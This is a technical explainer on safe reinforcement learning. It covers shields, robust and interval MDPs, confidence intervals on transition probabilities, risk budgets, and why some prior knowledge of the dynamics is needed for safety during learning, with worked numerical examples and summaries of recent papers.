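The sharper bound can't be improved in general. Suppose the refuge in the earlier example has a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step, but the model gives that chance as zero. The true risk over 100 steps is then 9.5%. Lobel and Parr use a similar two-state example to show that their bound on errors in expected reward is tight. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how the model is learned, because a better analysis of the same error won't help.

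Using the bound directly requires a lot of data. To keep Tε below 0.05 over 200 steps, the designer needs ε below 0.00025. By a standard formula, it takes about 30 million samples to estimate even one probability that precisely with 95% confidence.

The general bound also often greatly overestimates the change in risk. On the ten-cell strip of sand above the crater, raising the chance of a slide from 10% to 11% raises the risk from about one in four billion to one in 1.4 billion. For an error of 0.01 over 50 steps, the bound allows a change of 39 percentage points, because it is calculated as if any error could lead straight to disaster.

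### What the designer has to know

A zero-risk guarantee depends only on the model's graph, which lists the possible next states for each state and action. The zero-risk set is the same whether the sand slides 10% or 40% of the time. For a risk limit between 0 and 1, the designer also needs the transition probabilities, or at least bounds on them.

A transition missing from the graph invalidates both guarantees. Suppose the graph omits a rockfall that sweeps the rover off its supposedly safe route with probability 0.0001 per step. The promised risk is zero, but the true risk over 200 steps is about 2%. Including an impossible transition only makes the rover more cautious.

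Data alone can't show that a transition is impossible. If the rover tries a move 1,000 times and never slides, the chance of a slide could still be as high as 0.37%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, the chance of at least one slide in 200 moves would be 52%.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a common workaround, which is to assume that every possible transition has at least some known probability p_min. Once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed transitions add up to more than 1 − p_min, any other transition would have a probability below p_min, so the assumption rules it out. On a map of 1,600 cells with five actions, ruling out other outcomes for a move that always has the same outcome takes about 2,000 trials if p_min is 0.01 and about 20,000 if it is 0.001, at an overall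 confidence of 95%. These trials don't test the assumption itself, since a rockfall rarer than p_min would go unnoticed.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust MDP replaces each transition distribution with a set of distributions. An interval MDP, used earlier to divide continuous space into regions, is a robust MDP in which each probability has a range. Here the ranges express what the designer doesn't know about the probabilities. The upper bound on minimal risk comes from

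U(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise U(s) = min_a max_μ Σ_{s′} μ(s′) · U(s′)

where μ ranges over the set for state s and action a. The agent chooses the safest action, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the most dangerous distribution that the data allow.

Take the short cut past the icy slope, with ranges around the earlier probabilities:

| Case | Chance of landing on the slope | Chance of escaping from it | Risk of the short cut |
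|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| estimate | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| worst | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.10 |

With a risk limit of 0.08, a shield based on the estimates allows the short cut, while a shield based on the worst case blocks it. If the true probabilities are 0.24 and 0.64, the risk is 0.086, so the first shield allows a short cut that exceeds the limit.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build such a shield from a fixed log of an older policy's behaviour. They assume that the designer knows the graph, the unsafe states and the target states. For a transition whose state-action pair appears N times in the log, the interval extends

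√( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

on each side of the estimate. Here δ_T is the total failure probability divided by the number of transitions, so all the intervals are right together with the stated confidence.

The map has 1,600 cells, with five actions per cell and two outcomes per action, which gives 16,000 transitions. If the rover slid in 100 of 1,000 trials and the total failure probability is 0.05, the range for the probability of a slide is 0.02 to 0.18. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives about 0.06 to 0.15. Even at 0.15, the risk on the strip of sand is about one in 40 million, so working with the ranges directly is much less cautious than applying Tε.

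Galesloot and colleagues' shield checks whether the agent could still reach a target safely with high enough probability from its current state. It does not count risks already taken, so the total risk can exceed the limit, as with the two patches of sand. In tests on four benchmarks, adding the shield to an existing offline learning method usually improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

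### The robust shield of June 2026

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues do limit the total risk, by extending risk budgets to robust MDPs. Their method has three stages:

1. A program samples every state-action pair in a simulator and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition.
2. It solves the worst-case equation by iteration to get an upper bound U on minimal risk.
3. The agent learns under a shield that checks its risk budgets against the worst distributions in the sets.

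The agent names action probabilities w and next budgets q′ as before, except that a budget may now also depend on the action. The coherence condition uses the worst distribution in each set:

Σ_a w(a) · max_μ Σ_{s′} μ(s′) · q′(a, s′) ≤ q

If the true probabilities lie in the sets, the average budget can't rise, and every policy the shield accepts has a total risk of at most ν. This holds over an infinite horizon, during and after learning. In the experiments, the sets contained the true probabilities with at least 95% confidence (Δ = 0.05).

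The guarantee doesn't cover the sampling in the first stage. The program has to try every action in every state, including states at the edge of a pit, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on Mars. The simulator must also have the same transition probabilities as the real environment, or the intervals will be accurate for the simulator but not for the real environment.

The researchers tested two versions each of media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pacman. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair, or up to 22.5 million samples in total on the 225-cell grid with five actions. In one version of the grid task, an agent that touched a bomb had to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more, with a required success probability of 99%. The shield needed 22 memory states per cell to track this rule, or 4,950 states in all.

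The experiments compared four shields: one with the true transition probabilities, one with point estimates, and two robust ones, with and without a known transition graph. The robust shields met the risk limit whenever the program could construct them. In a version of Pacman with slippery moves, small samples left the sets of possible probabilities so wide that no robust shield could guarantee the required safety. The shield with point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit with small and moderate samples. As the samples grew, the robust shields' rewards approached those of the shield with the true probabilities.

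The evidence for the strictest limits is weaker. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and even if all 15 are safe, the risk could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The limit for ordinary Pacman was 5%, so the theorem is a better reason for trust there than any single evaluation.

A further theorem bounds the reward lost through ignorance of the probabilities, and Tε reappears in it. Let η be the largest distance between a true distribution and any member of its set, and κ the margin by which some policy beats the risk limit in the worst case. Even if the program calculates all minimal risks perfectly, the loss may be as large as this share of the full range of possible rewards:

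γ^T + Tη / (κ + Tη)

The designer may choose the T that gives the smallest value. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and κ = 0.05, the bound is about 9% if η is 0.00001, but 91% if η is 0.001. With 20,000 samples, the interval for a 10% slide on the 1,600-cell map is still about ±0.01. The rewards in the experiments are therefore much better than the theorem guarantees.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can divide its budget freely among the next states. To simplify learning, the program instead gives each next state its minimal risk plus the same extra margin. Like the similar rule in ProSh, this can waste budget on states that don't need it, but it doesn't affect safety.

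### Learning the probabilities on the job

The adaptive method that Brorholt and colleagues published in August 2026 does not need a simulator that can start in any state. The designer supplies the graph, and the agent estimates the probabilities from its own experience. By default, the program recalculates the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows actions whose worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action meets that limit, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

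Before the first update there are no data, so nearly every action looks too dangerous and the shield mostly relies on this fallback. A stricter shield wouldn't help, because the agent can't learn that an action is safe if the shield never lets it try that action.

When the researchers restricted random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five environments it missed better ones. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. In an episode of 100 steps, the chance that the agent ignores the shield at least once is more than 99%.

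This exploration prevents the shield from guaranteeing safety during training. The default method for calculating intervals also has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. An alternative uses intervals like those of Galesloot and colleagues with 90% confidence, but the failure probability applies to only one model, and the program doesn't divide it among successive updates.

In most environments, the adaptive agent had about as many accidents during training as an agent whose shield used the true probabilities, but it sometimes earned less reward. In a task with checkpoints near a gravity well, an unshielded agent earned 30.4, but its final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes. The agent shielded with the true probabilities earned 19.9 and crashed in 4.5%, while the adaptive agent earned 8.3 and crashed in 3.9%.

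More frequent updates did not reliably help. The table gives the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy, with the reward in brackets, averaged over 100 runs.

| Episodes between updates | Avoiding another aircraft | Passing a predator | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% (14.9) | 9.7% (−10.7) | 0.0% (−2.3) |
| 1,000 | 8.3% (14.9) | 4.5% (5.3) | 3.9% (8.3) |
| 2,000 | 7.0% (14.7) | 4.0% (6.1) | 8.2% (12.9) |

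In the aircraft task, even the default policy exceeded 5%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and gathers data on it. Other routes then look worse because their intervals are wider, so the shield keeps the agent on the first route even if a safer one exists. Early updates probably make this worse by fixing the route before the agent has gathered much data on others.

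### Starting from one safe control

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) assumes even less about the transitions. The designer supplies at least one control setting known to be safe and one known to bring the system back to where it can restart, but no graph or probabilities. The state is continuous, and its distribution must vary smoothly with time and the control settings.

The program repeats each chosen setting many times, estimates the distribution of the state, and uses a kernel to predict the effects of similar settings. Its safety condition requires the system to be safe with probability at least 1 − ε at each moment separately, like the probabilistic predictive filter described earlier, so the chance that a run is unsafe at some point can exceed ε. This is weaker than the multi-step requirement described in the previous section, which matched the paper's description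 of trajectories that remain safe.

The theorem also requires a lot of data. For sufficiently smooth systems, it is enough if the number of repetitions per setting grows as the cube of the number of settings tried. For 1,000 settings, that means on the order of a billion repetitions each, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiment tried 1,000 settings on a simulated robot in two dimensions, with 200 simulated runs for each estimate.

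The program's caution left much of the system unexplored. With ε = 0.1, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities over 1,000 settings was 0.70, compared with 0.002 when the program ignored safety. An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, but it probably comes mostly from underestimating safety. This kind of estimate falls towards zero far from the data, so the program treats settings it hasn't learned about as unsafe.

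### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, state that nobody can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. Suppose a rover knows nothing about its controls, and the command "east" might either move it to firm ground or drop it into a pit. Before its first move, the rover has the same data in both cases, so it chooses "east" with the same probability in both. If the guarantee has to hold in both cases, that probability must be zero. The same argument applies to every other command, including "stay put", so the rover has no permitted action.

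If transitions were deterministic, a single trial would show whether a command is safe, but when they are random, a safe trial shows only that the command doesn't always fail.

Zhao and colleagues respond by weakening the guarantee. Their method limits the expected value of the largest cost in an episode, which doesn't rule out violations. The alternative is to supply enough knowledge to exclude the bad worlds. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, do this for unknown but certain moves. They assume a safe starting set with known routes between its states, and Lipschitz constants for the transition rule:

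distance between outcomes ≤ L_s · (distance between states) + L_a · (distance between actions)

Suppose a motor setting of 1.0 moves the rover one metre, and L_a is 1 metre per unit. From the same starting place, a setting of 1.2 must then move the rover to within 20 centimetres of where it stopped before. If a way back is known from every point in that range, the rover may try the new setting. Each trial narrows the possible outcomes of other trials. The guarantee holds with certainty if the constants are large enough.

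Prior knowledge can also take the form of a safe policy or an emergency stop, as in the previous section. The designer then doesn't have to describe the dynamics, but knowing that the policy or stop works is itself knowledge of what certain actions do. The methods in this section need the following:

| Method | What the designer supplies | Where the data come from | Guarantee while collecting data |
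|---|---|---|---|
| Galesloot and colleagues | graph, unsafe and target states | log of an older policy | none from the method |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) | unsafe states, and graph or smallest transition probability | simulator that can start anywhere | none, but accidents are simulated |
| Brorholt and colleagues | graph and unsafe states | the agent's own trips | none |
| *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* | safe region, safe and returning controls, smoothness and norm bounds | the system's own runs | limited risk at each moment, with high probability |
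| Bıyık and colleagues | safe starting set, Lipschitz constants | the agent's own moves | certain, if moves are deterministic |

A designer who is unsure whether a transition is possible can include it in the graph to be safe, but then needs data showing that it is rare. Suppose the designer of the 1,600-cell map adds a possible fall into a crater to every action, and no fall occurs in 1,000 trials of each action in each cell. With 95% confidence for the whole map, the upper bound on the probability of a fall is still 1.4% per move, which gives a worst-case risk of about 50% over 50 moves. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 13,400 trials of every action in every cell, all without a fall.
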